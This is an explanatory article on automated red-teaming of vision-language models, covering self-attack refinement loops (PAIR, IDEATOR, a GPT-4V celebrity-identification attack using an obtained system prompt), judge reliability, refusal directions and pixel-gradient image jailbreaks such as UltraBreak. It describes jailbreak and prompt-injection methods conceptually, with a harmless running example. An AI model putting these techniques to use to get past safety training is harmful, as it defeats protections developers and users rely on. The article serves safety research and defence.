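# Vision-language models that refine attacks on themselves

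## What does it mean for a vision-language model to refine attacks on itself?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Users of VLMs such as GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude can upload a photograph of a receipt or a street sign and ask about it. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as help with building a weapon. They then look for failures in that training by red teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to find and fix its weaknesses. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the term to US military simulations of the 1960s meant to anticipate Soviet threats.

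Much of the work is now automated. A model writes an attack, the system under test responds, and the model uses that response to write a better attack. If the same model is both attacker and target, it is refining attacks on itself. Researchers use this phrase, or similar ones, for several quite different arrangements.

### How a picture reaches the language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers called a vector. A picture has no tokens, so most VLMs add two parts in front of an ordinary language model. A vision encoder turns the picture into vectors that capture what it shows, and a connector converts those vectors into the format of token vectors so that the language model can process them alongside the user's words.

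The simplest version appears in MiniGPT-4, a small open research model from 2023. According to *IDEATOR* (2024), MiniGPT-4's developers linked an already trained vision encoder and language model with a single projection layer, leaving both unchanged. The layer essentially multiplies each of the encoder's vectors *v* by a learned matrix *W*, and *Wv* enters the language model as if it were another word. InstructBLIP, another research model, has a more elaborate connector that picks out the visual features relevant to the user's instruction. The newer Qwen3-VL, which Cui, Pang and colleagues (2026) used as an attacker in *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker*, also consists of a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. Some models, such as Meta's Chameleon, instead handle image and text tokens together from the start.

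The design matters for safety because a photograph of a lavender field and the words "lavender field" reach the language model as different vectors, so refusals learned from text may or may not carry over to pictures.

### What safety training does

A model first learns from large amounts of text and images, much of it from the internet, and picks up harmful abilities along with useful ones. Developers then train it further. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, names the two usual methods: fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model learns to produce answers that people prefer. Both methods make unwanted outputs less likely but do not rule them out.

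In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) used a deliberately silly rule that any output containing the word "purple" was unsafe, and trained three small language models to avoid the word. Before training, one of them avoided it on only 10.9 percent of test questions that invited it. Afterwards, the best-trained version of each model avoided it on all of them. When asked what red and blue make, one model replied that the result is a colour between the two.

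Kim and colleagues then used the models' own weights to search for strings of characters that would make the trained models output "purple" again. Against these strings, the models avoided the word at most 3.5 percent of the time. Training on such strings restored a perfect score against new strings of the same sort, but the scores fell below 9 percent after another search. These were 7-billion-parameter models, tiny by 2026 standards, so the results are weak evidence about current products. But a vague definition of harm doesn't explain the failure. The models failed because they had learned to avoid "purple" on the kinds of input they had trained on, and the attacks used other kinds.

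(A filter that blocks any answer containing the word would have solved this particular problem. Dangerous advice has no such convenient spelling.)

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Suppose a developer has trained a VLM in the same way. A user uploads a photograph of a lavender field and asks what colour the flowers are, and the model answers "somewhere between blue and red". If the user keeps trying until the model writes "purple", the input that worked is a jailbreak, which is any input that gets a model to produce content its safety training should make it refuse.

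In a prompt injection, a third party diverts the model from the user's task by putting instructions in material the model reads. For example, an honest user might give the VLM a screenshot of a gardening website and ask for a summary, but the site's owner has hidden a line in the page that tells any model reading it to work "purple" into its reply. The user may never learn why the word appeared. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user is the adversary and gets the model to break the developer's restrictions. According to NIST, language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they receive data and instructions through the same channel.

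People often confuse the two. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI security, complained of readers who said "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. Technical terminology can add to the confusion, since NIST also uses the term *direct* prompt injection for a user's attempt to override the developer's instructions. The difference matters in practice because injected instructions are often for ordinary actions, such as sending a file to an address, and learning only to refuse dangerous content doesn't prepare a model to refuse them.

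### The roles in an attack

The target is the model under attack, which in the lavender example is the VLM that avoids "purple". The attacker is the model or system that searches for attacks on the target. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026) split the attacker's job between a critic, which explains why the last attack failed, and a proposer, which uses that explanation to produce the next attack. A judge, which may be a person, a program or a model, decides whether an attack succeeded.

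One round might go like this. The proposer submits the photograph with a plain question about colour. The target replies with "somewhere between blue and red". The judge, in this case a few lines of code that look for six letters in a row, records a failure. The critic observes that the question left room for a description, and the proposer writes a question that leaves less. Kang and colleagues put the same thing in symbols. Call the goal *q*, the *k*-th attack *x*ₖ, and the record of everything the target did in response *τ*ₖ. Then:

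- the judge computes *y*ₖ = J(*q*, *τ*ₖ), which is 1 for success and 0 for failure;
- after a failure, the critic computes *c*ₖ = C(*τ*ₖ);
- the proposer computes *x*ₖ₊₁ = P(*x*ₖ, *c*ₖ), and the next round begins.

The loop ends when an attack succeeds or the allowed attempts run out. The formulas apply whether one model is critic, proposer and target at once or each role goes to a different system.

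Judging whether an attack succeeded is easy for "purple" but hard for almost everything else. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) compared six automatic judges with a panel of three human experts on 100 prompts and responses. GPT-4 agreed with the panel's majority most often, 88 percent of the time. The weakest judge missed 74 percent of the jailbreaks. For their own experiments, Chao and colleagues used Llama Guard, which wrongly reported a jailbreak in only 7 percent of harmless cases but missed 47 percent of real jailbreaks. They chose it because they preferred to undercount, so their success rates are probably too low.

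The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of test goals on which it succeeds within a stated budget of attempts. The percentage is hard to interpret without the budget. Suppose the lavender attacker makes twenty attempts on each of ten photographs of purple things, and gets the model to say the target word once for each of five photographs. The ASR is 50 percent. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) divides by attempts instead of goals, and requires four of five judges to agree on each success. By attempts, the attacker's five successes in 200 tries give an ASR of 2.5 percent. Both figures are correct, but ASRs from different studies may not be comparable because they may use different denominators.

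An attacker with black-box access sees only the target's outputs, while one with white-box access also has the weights. It can use them to compute gradients, which show how a tiny change to each pixel of the lavender photograph would raise or lower the probability of "purple". Images suit this method because, as *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, they can vary continuously, while text is made of discrete tokens.

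A model can attack itself without white-box access, because it runs on its weights but cannot read them. *IDEATOR* assumes black-box access even though its main test uses the same model as attacker and target. Some cases fall between black-box and white-box access. OpenAI's GPT-Red, an attacker model that Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) present in *GPT-Red*, could only query its targets, but sometimes got back a full record of a target's actions and the probability of each token.

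### Why researchers gave the job to models

Human red teamers are slow and cost money. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) released 38,961 attacks, a large collection at the time. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues had a language model write half a million test questions. They argued that the cost of human testers limits the number and variety of tests, and cited Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but missed one, and it took Tay offline after users provoked the chatbot into sending racist tweets to more than 50,000 followers.

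In their method, a "red" language model wrote questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier flagged the offensive answers. Both the red model and the chatbot were built on Gopher, DeepMind's model with 280 billion parameters. Of the half-million questions, 18,444, or 3.7 percent, drew an offensive reply. Perez and colleagues then trained the red model to draw such replies more often. The strongest version succeeded more than 40 percent of the time, but 78 percent of its questions contained the word "invisible" because it had learned to repeat one line of questioning that worked. A developer who patched that one weakness would have learned little about the others, which is why later researchers working on automated attacks emphasize variety so much.

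The red model in the basic version of this set-up never received the chatbot's reply to a particular question. In October 2023, Chao and colleagues introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), an algorithm in which the attacker received its own last prompt, the target's response and the judge's score, and then wrote a new prompt. It needed only black-box access to the target. They usually ran 30 separate lines of attack with up to three rounds in each, and PAIR often found a jailbreak in fewer than 20 queries, compared with about 256,000 for the leading gradient-based method. Chao and colleagues noted that writing jailbreaks by hand took creativity and a great deal of time, and exposed people to large amounts of toxic text.

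The first self-attack on a commercial VLM dates from the same weeks. In *Jailbreaking GPT-4V via Self-Adversarial Attacks with System Prompts*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4V write attacks on itself because they hypothesized that a model understands its own safety training better than that of other models.

Developers now have another motive, because successful attacks make good training data. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's announcement of its attacker model, human exercises produce valuable examples but cannot supply the volume and diversity of attacks that training needs. Developers also have to test each release again, because attacks that broke last year's model provide only limited evidence about this year's.

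### Four meanings of "itself"

The information an attacker can have about its target depends on how closely the two are related, and the published studies cover four kinds of relationship.

In the closest case, the VLM is questioned about its refusal in the same conversation. It has just declined to write "purple", and the next message asks it why. Its context still contains everything that led up to the refusal: the developer's instructions, the photograph and, in some systems, its own written reasoning. Kang and colleagues call this self-criticism, and self-proposal if the same conversation must also produce the next attack.

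A new session of the same model has identical weights and an empty memory. It may share the target's blind spots, but its only information about the lavender episode is what somebody passes on to it. *IDEATOR*'s main test uses this arrangement, with MiniGPT-4 attacking MiniGPT-4, as does the work of Wu and colleagues on GPT-4V.

The attacker may be a modified or further-trained copy of the target. OpenAI started GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5, then trained it to attack a range of models, including GPT-5.5. The attackers that Perez and colleagues trained are also copies of this kind. Such a copy may keep some of what it shared with the target, but training it to attack also gives it skills and tendencies that the target lacks.

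Finally, the attacker may be a different VLM from the target. Cui and colleagues used a Qwen model to attack GPT-4o, Gemini and Seed 2.0, which are all made by other companies. The Qwen model worked only in text and a separate image generator drew the images, so the attacker never used its own vision encoder.

*TreeTeaming* (Li, Li and Shao, 2026) used a text-only language model to direct attacks on 12 VLMs. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairings of language models, and in any grid of that size most pairings join two different models.

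| Study | Attacker | Target | Relation | Images in the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | Gopher, prompted or further trained | Chatbot built on Gopher | New session, or further-trained copy | No |
| Chao and colleagues (PAIR) | Mainly Mixtral | Seven other language models | Another model | No |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4V, with human editing of the strongest prompts | GPT-4V | New session | Yes, but only the text changes |
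| *IDEATOR*, main test | MiniGPT-4 | MiniGPT-4 | New session | Yes |
| Panfilov and colleagues | Many language models | Many language models | Mostly another model | No |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B, a text model | 12 VLMs | Another model | Yes |
| Wallace and colleagues | GPT-Red, trained from GPT-5.5 | OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5 | Further-trained copy, or another model | Some |
| Cui and colleagues (MAMJ) | Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | GPT-4o, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, Seed 2.0 | Another VLM | Yes |
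| Kang and colleagues | Same model as the target | GPT-5.1, Gemini-3.1-Pro and others, as tool-using agents | Same conversation against new session | No |

Only Kang and colleagues test self-attack within the same conversation, and their agents faced no image attacks. For image attacks on VLMs, the closest case in the table to a literal self-attack is one session of a model attacking another session of the same model.

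Even those cases only loosely fit the idea of a model attacking itself. The full title of *IDEATOR* describes jailbreaking large VLMs "using themselves", which fits its main test, in which MiniGPT-4 attacks itself. MiniGPT-4 can only write descriptions of pictures, so the pictures came from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The study also tried the attacks that worked on MiniGPT-4 against three other VLMs to measure transfer, the success of an attack on a model other than the one it was developed against. For its public benchmark of 3,654 attack samples, it switched to Gemini as the attacker and tested 11 models. Wu and colleagues name GPT-4 as the attacker in their abstract but GPT-4V in their account of the method, and their highest success rate came after people had reworked the prompts.

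Models can share a family name without being the same model. Several of the 12 targets in *TreeTeaming* are Qwen VLMs, which are related to the Qwen text model that directs the attacks but are separate models with their own training. Even systems with identical weights can behave differently. Kang and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 inside two agent frameworks, the software that supplies a model with its tools and instructions, and the same attack method succeeded at different rates in each.

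If MiniGPT-4 has a high success rate when attacking itself, it may be because a model has some special grasp of its own weaknesses. It may equally be because the target was easy to break, or because the attacker was willing to write attacks at all. *IDEATOR* reports choosing a version of MiniGPT-4 built on the language model Vicuna because Vicuna is more permissive about such requests than LLaMA, the obvious alternative. To separate self-knowledge from willingness, an experiment has to keep the target fixed and change only which model criticises the attacks and which model proposes them.

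## How does the refinement loop work?

In the main test of *IDEATOR*, one session of MiniGPT-4 attacks another. A researcher supplies a goal, a short description of something the target should refuse to produce. The two sessions then exchange pictures, text and responses without human help, and people read the results afterwards.

### One round

The attacker starts with only the goal. It writes a text for the target and a description of a picture. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, an image generator, turns the description into a picture. The target receives the picture and the text together and responds.

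For the next round, the attacker gets back the picture and the response. It now writes an analysis of why the last attempt failed, followed by a new picture description and a new text. The analysis comes first because each token a language model writes depends on the ones before it, so the analysis can shape the new attack. Researchers call this technique chain-of-thought reasoning.

The notation of Kang and colleagues fits this process once it has a step for the picture. Write *d*ₖ for the picture description in round *k*, *t*ₖ for the text and G for the image generator. Then:

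- the generator draws *I*ₖ = G(*d*ₖ), and the attack is the pair *x*ₖ = (*I*ₖ, *t*ₖ);
- the target responds, which gives the record *τ*ₖ = T(*x*ₖ);
- the judge and the critic work from *τ*ₖ as before, giving the verdict *y*ₖ and, after a failure, the diagnosis *c*ₖ;
- the proposer computes (*d*ₖ₊₁, *t*ₖ₊₁) = P(*x*ₖ, *c*ₖ).

In *IDEATOR*, the same model acts as critic and proposer within a single output. It writes its analysis, *c*ₖ, and continues directly to the next attack. The loop has no judge, which affects how to read the query counts below.

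### What each role sees

| Role | Receives | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker (critic and proposer) | The goal, its own earlier output in this line of attack, the last picture and the last response | A diagnosis, a picture description and a text |
| Image generator | The picture description | A picture |
| Target | The current picture and text | A response |
| Judge (people, after the run) | The target's responses | A verdict |

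The attacker has access to the earlier rounds, but the target does not. The software adds a reminder of the goal to each response before passing it to the attacker, to keep the attacker on task over several rounds.

The target has no record of earlier attacks, so each attack has to work in a single message. The attacker can't lead the target gradually over one conversation, as some text-only methods do. But a single-message attack is easy to save and try on another model.

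Kang and colleagues divide the memory differently. When an attack on one of their agents fails, they keep the target's session open just long enough for the target to write a diagnosis. Only that diagnosis goes to the proposer, a separate session that also has the goal, the last attack and the history of earlier attempts. They then reset the agent's environment so that the next attack starts under the same conditions as the last.

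### Three rounds with a harmless goal

Take the VLM that avoids the word "purple", and let the goal be to make it write the word.

| Round | Attack | Target's response | Verdict | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A lavender field, with a plain question about its colour | "somewhere between blue and red" | 0 | The question left room for a description |
| 2 | One flower in close-up, with a narrower question | "pink" | 0 | The generator drew a pink flower |
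| 3 | The same question, with a corrected picture | "purple" | 1 | None needed |

The critic could diagnose the first failure from the response alone, but the second is harder to diagnose that way. A critic that read only the word "pink" might mistake it for another evasion and recommend changing the question again, although the question was fine. With the picture as well, the critic could see that the target had answered accurately. The proposer therefore keeps the question from round 2 and changes only the picture description.

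*IDEATOR*'s attacker gets the picture back, so it could at least notice such a mistake. Bad pictures may not be the usual reason attacks fail, though. In a qualitative inspection by hand of failed attacks in their own system, Cui and colleagues found that the large majority were refusals by the target and few were failures of the image generator. They give no count.

### Parallel lines and the stopping point

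If the first idea for an attack is poor, revising it may produce only variations on that idea. *IDEATOR* therefore runs seven lines of attack on each goal, with three rounds in each, for a maximum of 21 queries. Each line starts from the goal alone and uses nothing from the others.

If each line succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* lines succeeded would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With seven lines and a 30 percent chance each, at least one would succeed 92 percent of the time. *IDEATOR* uses this formula in an appendix to explain why combining different types of attack should help. Real lines are not independent, because they come from the same attacker and share its tendencies, so the formula probably overestimates their combined chance of success. In the experiments, adding lines and adding rounds both raised the ASR.

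The attacker also loses whatever it worked out on one goal when it begins the next, and Cui and colleagues criticise the method for this.

Most loops of this kind, including that of Kang and colleagues, stop at the first success. The published algorithm for *IDEATOR* doesn't check for success, so the attacker keeps revising even after an attack works. The algorithm runs all 21 rounds and returns every picture and text from them.

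### What the loop achieved on MiniGPT-4

The goals came from AdvBench, a public collection of requests for dangerous or illegal content. The researchers picked 100 at random and read the target's responses themselves. They counted an attack as successful only if the harmful content was relevant and actionable.

The attack success rate was 94 percent, compared with 35 percent for plain requests. MiniGPT-4 was easy to attack, since it complied with more than a third of the plain requests. But plain requests failed on 65 of the goals and the loop failed on only six, so the loop must have succeeded on at least 59 of those 65.

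The successful attacks took 5.34 queries on average. If the researchers ran the algorithm as published, they calculated this figure afterward, because the loop would have made 21 queries for every goal. An attacker would need a reliable judge to know when to stop. With a perfect judge, the average across all goals would have been about 6.3 queries, counting 21 for each of the six failures.

A white-box attack that altered both the image and the text also reached 94 percent, but it needed the target's weights and a set of training examples. MM-SafetyBench, a black-box method that makes its pictures by a fixed procedure and doesn't use the target's responses, reached 66 percent. The 28-point gap suggests that feedback helps, but MM-SafetyBench also differs from the refinement loop in how it makes pictures and how many attempts it gets, so feedback may not explain the whole gap.

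In a second test, on 40 harmful instructions in four categories, the loop raised the attack success rate from 30.8 to 100 percent for attacks on people's identity and from 33.3 to 66.7 percent for instructions about catastrophic risks to humanity.

### Transfer to other models

The researchers then took the attacks developed against MiniGPT-4 and gave them, unchanged, to three other VLMs.

| Model | No attack | MM-SafetyBench | Attacks developed on MiniGPT-4 |
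|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 7% | 46% | 82% |
| InstructBLIP | 12% | 29% | 88% |
| Chameleon | 16% | 22% | 75% |

All three models refused plain requests far more reliably than MiniGPT-4, the model the attacks came from. The attacks still raised the success rate by 59 to 76 percentage points, at least as much as on MiniGPT-4, which makes these results in one respect more impressive than the 94 percent.

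InstructBLIP is built on Vicuna, the same language model as MiniGPT-4, which may partly explain why its figure is the highest. But LLaVA ran on a version of Llama 2 with much stricter safety training, and Chameleon has a different architecture. Most of the weaknesses the loop found in MiniGPT-4 were therefore shared by the other models, which is some evidence against the idea that the attacker succeeded through private knowledge of itself.

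The public benchmark from *IDEATOR* extends the transfer test to stronger models. For the easier part, MiniGPT-4 attacked LLaVA-1.5 in five lines of two rounds each. For the harder part, Gemini models attacked GPT-4o mini in three lines of three rounds each. The researchers kept only the attacks that worked on those targets and tried them on 11 VLMs. The judge was Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which had also helped write the harder attacks. GPT-4o's ASR was 8.5 percent on the easier part and 46.3 percent on the harder part. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most robust model tested, had ASRs of 1.1 and 19.7 percent. GPT-4o mini had the highest ASR on the harder part, 72.2 percent, as expected, because those attacks were selected for having worked on it.

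Cui and colleagues re-ran the method in 2026 with a much more capable attacker, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, and three rounds per goal. On 1,680 test items, the ASR was 61.9 percent against GPT-4o, 56.7 percent against Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 62.9 percent against ByteDance's Seed 2.0. Fixed MM-SafetyBench attacks on the same items reached 10.1, 3.7 and 9.5 percent. These figures are not comparable with the 94 percent, because no model attacked itself and a model judged the responses, but they show that the loop's success was not limited to the weak research models of 2023.

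### The GPT-4V experiment of 2023

Wu and colleagues had finished their self-attack on GPT-4V by 20 October 2023. The goal was to make the model name the celebrities in 100 photographs. OpenAI had trained it to refuse to identify real people, even famous ones, and it refused every time Wu and colleagues asked directly.

The loop was simpler than the one above because the photograph stayed fixed while the text changed. The attacker wrote a text and the target responded. If the attack failed, the attacker read the response and tried again, for at most two rounds.

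Wu and colleagues obtained GPT-4V's system prompt, the confidential instructions that a developer places before the user's conversation, and gave it to the attacker. When they withheld it, the attacker produced nothing that worked within two rounds. Much of the attacker's information about itself therefore came from a document that any other model could have used.

| ASR, with correct identifications in brackets | English | Chinese | Thai |
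|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Self-generated attacks | 59% (52%) | 5% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| The same attacks after human editing | 99% (95%) | 82% (65%) | 54% (31%) |

Wu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model named any real person, even the wrong one. This is a fair way to test whether the model stopped refusing, but it poorly measures whether the model leaked someone's identity. In Chinese, for example, every name the model gave in response to the self-generated attacks was wrong.

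The Chinese and Thai attacks were translated from the English ones, so their figures may be low only because wording refined in one language loses its effect in another. Human editing made a large difference in all three languages, so the 99 percent the study is known for is the result of people and a model working together. The better figure for the model alone is 59 percent.

Wu and colleagues also give two figures for how often the loop produced a working attack within two rounds. The figure is about 39 percent in their description of the method, but their later analysis gives 12 percent after one round, rising to 27 percent after two. Since 12 and 27 add up to 39, the 27 percent may be the share of runs that first succeeded in the second round, though they don't word it that way. Either way, the second round more than doubled the share of runs that succeeded, although a fresh attempt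 without feedback might also have helped. These are percentages of runs, whereas the 59 percent is a share of photographs.

### How a refusal can mislead

The easiest feedback to get is the target's refusal. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* that ordinary refusals help this kind of attacker, because each one is evidence about which approaches the target recognises. They write that first attempts rarely succeed, but that the attacker can use the refusals to make better-informed attempts.

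Very different failures can produce the same final response. Kang and colleagues list several for agents: the model may have rejected the request at once, followed a higher-priority instruction, failed to find a file it needed, hit a tool error, or begun to follow the attack and stopped halfway. Each calls for a different revision, but a critic that receives only the final response has to guess which failure occurred. If it blames the wording when a file was missing, the next round will change the wording to no effect.

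### How a score can mislead

Cui and colleagues use a judge model to give each response a harmfulness score *s* from 1 to 5. They rescale it to *r* = (*s* − 1)/4, which runs from 0 to 1, and count 0.75 or more as a success. Unlike a yes-or-no verdict, the score distinguishes a response that nearly succeeded from a complete refusal, so the attacker can tell which failed attempt to build on.

A score alone doesn't show the attacker what to change. If every attempt in a batch gets a 1, the attacker can't rank them either. Cui and colleagues therefore use written critiques alongside scores.

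The score may also be wrong. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automatic judges with human majority votes on 596 responses. Three general chat models used as judges were usually right when they reported a jailbreak, with a precision of 0.81 to 0.94. But their recall, the share of real jailbreaks they caught, ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. In a separate stress test, many of the errors came from placing a single sentence of refusal before the harmful text. A loop that used a judge with low recall would discard attacks that had worked, and its critic would analyze them as failures.

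A false alarm, by contrast, ends the search early. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers in Munich and Montreal collected human labels for 6,642 responses to attacks on four open language models. On a balanced sample, automatic judges did little better than chance. JailJudge, for example, scored between 0.48 and 0.64 on outputs from Llama 3.1 8B, where 0.5 means the judge ranks harmful and harmless responses no better than random guessing.

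That result comes from difficult cases rather than ordinary refusals, because the researchers labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. But a loop that stops at the first positive verdict also stops on this kind of response.

The same researchers followed several attacks through their stages and found no clear rise in harmfulness as rated by people, so a rising score is weak evidence of a better attack. They recommend collecting several positive verdicts for each goal before believing any of them. The attacks they studied were text-only and most worked quite differently from *IDEATOR*, so the finding doesn't show that *IDEATOR*'s revisions were useless.

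Zhao and colleagues built a defence that exploits the judge's errors. When their system detects that a model has refused a request, it replaces the refusal with a harmless reply that looks like a successful jailbreak. The attacker's judge classifies the reply as a success, and the loop stops. In their best case, the ASR of one iterative attack on a small Qwen model fell from 94 percent to zero. The effect was sometimes slight against an attack that builds up over a whole conversation. On a Llama model, for example, that attack's ASR fell only from 79 to 69 percent.

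The test may have favoured the defence, because GPT-4.1 mini served as both the attacker's judge and the defence's rehearsal judge, which checked whether each decoy was convincing. An attacker with a different judge, or a person who read the replies, might be harder to fool.

### How a diagnosis can mislead

A written diagnosis is the most informative kind of feedback because it can include both a cause and a remedy, but it can also be fluent and wrong. There is little direct evidence on how often critics in attack loops identify the right cause. *LEDGE* (2026) measured how often critics do so in a harmless setting, where a model draws a picture from a description, a critic lists what is wrong with it, and an editor makes the changes.

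On 1,324 faulty pictures, a critic without special training identified exactly the right set of changes 33.3 percent of the time. Training on correct answers raised this to 70.8 percent. A simple rule that ignored the picture and always recommended the most common correction for that type of task was exactly right 49.1 percent of the time, though it had the advantage of being tuned on the test failures. A critic can therefore seem perceptive by repeating what usually goes wrong. In an attack loop, a critic that attributed every failure to wording would sometimes be right without using any information from the response.

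According to *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that improve models through written feedback, self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the blind spots of the model it is correcting. This is another risk of self-attack. When MiniGPT-4 examines a picture that it described for another copy of MiniGPT-4, both copies use the same vision encoder, so both miss any detail the encoder misses. The shared encoder can help, because the critic sees the picture much as the target did, but it hurts when the missed detail is the reason for the failure.

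One remedy is to test the advice before keeping it. Cui and colleagues have a critic examine failed attacks, and a second model rewrites the attacker's general strategy based on the criticism. They run the old and new strategies on the same batch of goals and keep the new one only if its average score is higher. This filters out plausible but useless advice, as long as the judge's scores are reliable. *IDEATOR* has no such test, so each round builds on the one before, whether or not the last revision helped.

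## What does the image add?

Suppose the developer trains the VLM to avoid "purple" using only written questions, such as "What colour is lavender?" A user then uploads the lavender photograph and asks, "What colour is this?" The question could be about anything and the photograph only shows a field, so the model has to combine the two to notice that the answer is "purple".

*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts safety tests by whether the harm is in the text alone, in the image alone, or only in the combination. The lavender question is of the third kind, since its text and image are each harmless on their own. Training on text covers only the first kind directly, but an attacker who controls both the text and the image can use all three.

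### Why training on text may not carry over

*Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) measured the effect of moving the same request from the text to the picture, using 100 test items and three VLMs that reason in writing before answering. Each model received simple written safety guidance. Moving the request to the picture raised the attack success rate from 0 to 51.5 percent on LLaVA-CoT, from 2 to 21 percent on MiMo-VL-7B-RL, and from 25.3 to 39.2 percent on R1-OneVision. The experiment tested guidance given at the time of use, so it is only indirect evidence about training.

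Several groups have looked for the cause inside the models. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) examined individual neurons, the small computing units of a network, in 10 VLMs. A model refused harmful text mainly through about 88 neurons, 0.01 percent of its total. For harmful pictures, the researchers confirmed between zero and nine such neurons. Even models built to handle images and text together from the start showed this difference, so building them that way doesn't seem to solve the problem.

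Other work measures a "refusal direction", usually by averaging a model's internal vectors for text requests it refuses and subtracting the average for requests it accepts: *r* = *μ*(refused) − *μ*(accepted). The further a new input's vector lies along *r*, the more the input resembles something the model would refuse. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) found that both safe and unsafe pictures lie far along this direction, because something common to all pictures pushes them that way. Re-centring the vectors to remove this common part separated safe pictures from unsafe ones, so the model had represented the difference even though the scale derived from text had not picked it up.

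*Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) instead measured how close a picture's vectors are to the region where the language model represents dangerous words. The vectors were further from that region in successful attacks than in attacks that triggered the model's defences. The two results use different scales and are hard to combine into one explanation, but both suggest that pictures give an unreliable signal to safety mechanisms trained on text.

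Timing may also matter. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) suggests that a model may check for harm before it has worked out what the picture and text mean together. The evidence is a weaker refusal signal in the model's later layers, and the researchers call this part of their work preliminary.

Some failures may come more from poor reasoning than from poor safety training. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) tested VLMs on pictures and captions that were harmless separately but harmful together. The models reliably understood each part but failed to connect them. When the researchers changed the detail that made a pair harmful, the models' verdicts changed little. Training on examples labelled harmful or harmless helped with similar examples but carried over poorly to other kinds of harm, much as training on "purple" had failed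 on new kinds of input.

### Searching through pixels

An attacker can search for a harmful picture in two very different ways. With white-box access, it can adjust the pixels directly. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Let *L*(*x*) measure how far the target's answer to picture *x* is from the answer the attacker wants. The attacker reduces *L* by repeatedly taking a small step of size *η* against its gradient:

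*x* ← *x* − *η*∇*L*(*x*)

Without the target's weights, the attacker has to run this search on an open model, called a surrogate, and the resulting picture often fails on the target. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) studied more than 40 VLMs and found it very hard to make a picture that worked broadly across them. Transfer partly succeeded between models that started out identical and then received somewhat different training. It failed when the training had a different number of stages, which suggests that transfer depends strongly on the link between the vision encoder and the language model. The researchers also suggest that a picture may have so many adjustable numbers that the search finds a pattern that works only on the surrogate.

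Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, tried to fix this with an attack called UltraBreak. They limited the patterns the search could use, to make it less likely to rely on individual pixels, and rewarded answers with the right meaning instead of one exact wording. They ran the search on a single surrogate model, Qwen2-VL-7B, and made one image to use with every harmful request.

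On AdvBench, the attack raised the average ASR on five other open models from 6 to 52.2 percent. It also changes the wording of the request, so some of the increase may come from the text. Cui, Li and colleagues tested this on four of the five models by removing the picture. The average ASR was about 6 percent for plain requests, 25.5 percent with the new wording alone, and 57.6 percent with the picture as well, so the wording added 19 points and the picture 32. A picture optimised without the limits on patterns reached only 29.9 percent, so attaching just any optimised picture was not enough.

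The averages combine very different results across models. On one LLaVA model, the wording alone reached an attack success rate of 91.2 percent and the picture added less than two percentage points, while on Qwen-VL-Chat the picture raised the rate from 10.4 to 71.9 percent.

Transfer to commercial models was weaker. On three small ones, GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, the average ASR rose from 20 to 32.3 percent. It rose only from 24 to 26 percent on GPT-5, and fell from 30 to 20 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The percentages suggest a test of about 50 requests, so the gain on GPT-5 would be a single request. Cui, Li and colleagues attribute the weak transfer to the surrogate's small size, since larger surrogates generally transferred better in their other tests, but they lacked the computing power to try a very large one. Their results show that one surrogate can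 be enough to attack small open models, but give almost no evidence that the method works on large commercial ones.

### Searching through descriptions

*IDEATOR*'s attacker revises a description of the picture instead of its pixels, so each step changes what the picture shows, for example from a field to a single flower. Such pictures may transfer better to other models, because any model that can recognise a flower can recognise the one in the picture, whereas a pattern of pixels may affect only the surrogate.

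In *JPRO*, Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2025) tried the method with GPT-4.1 as the attacker. It worked on commercial models, as it did in the 2026 re-run with a Qwen attacker. On 2,000 harmful questions, the ASR was 51.4 percent against GPT-4o, 54 percent against GPT-4.1 and 56.8 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with less than 4 percent for plain requests to each. These attacks could adapt to their targets' responses, so the figures don't measure transfer and can't be compared directly with UltraBreak's.

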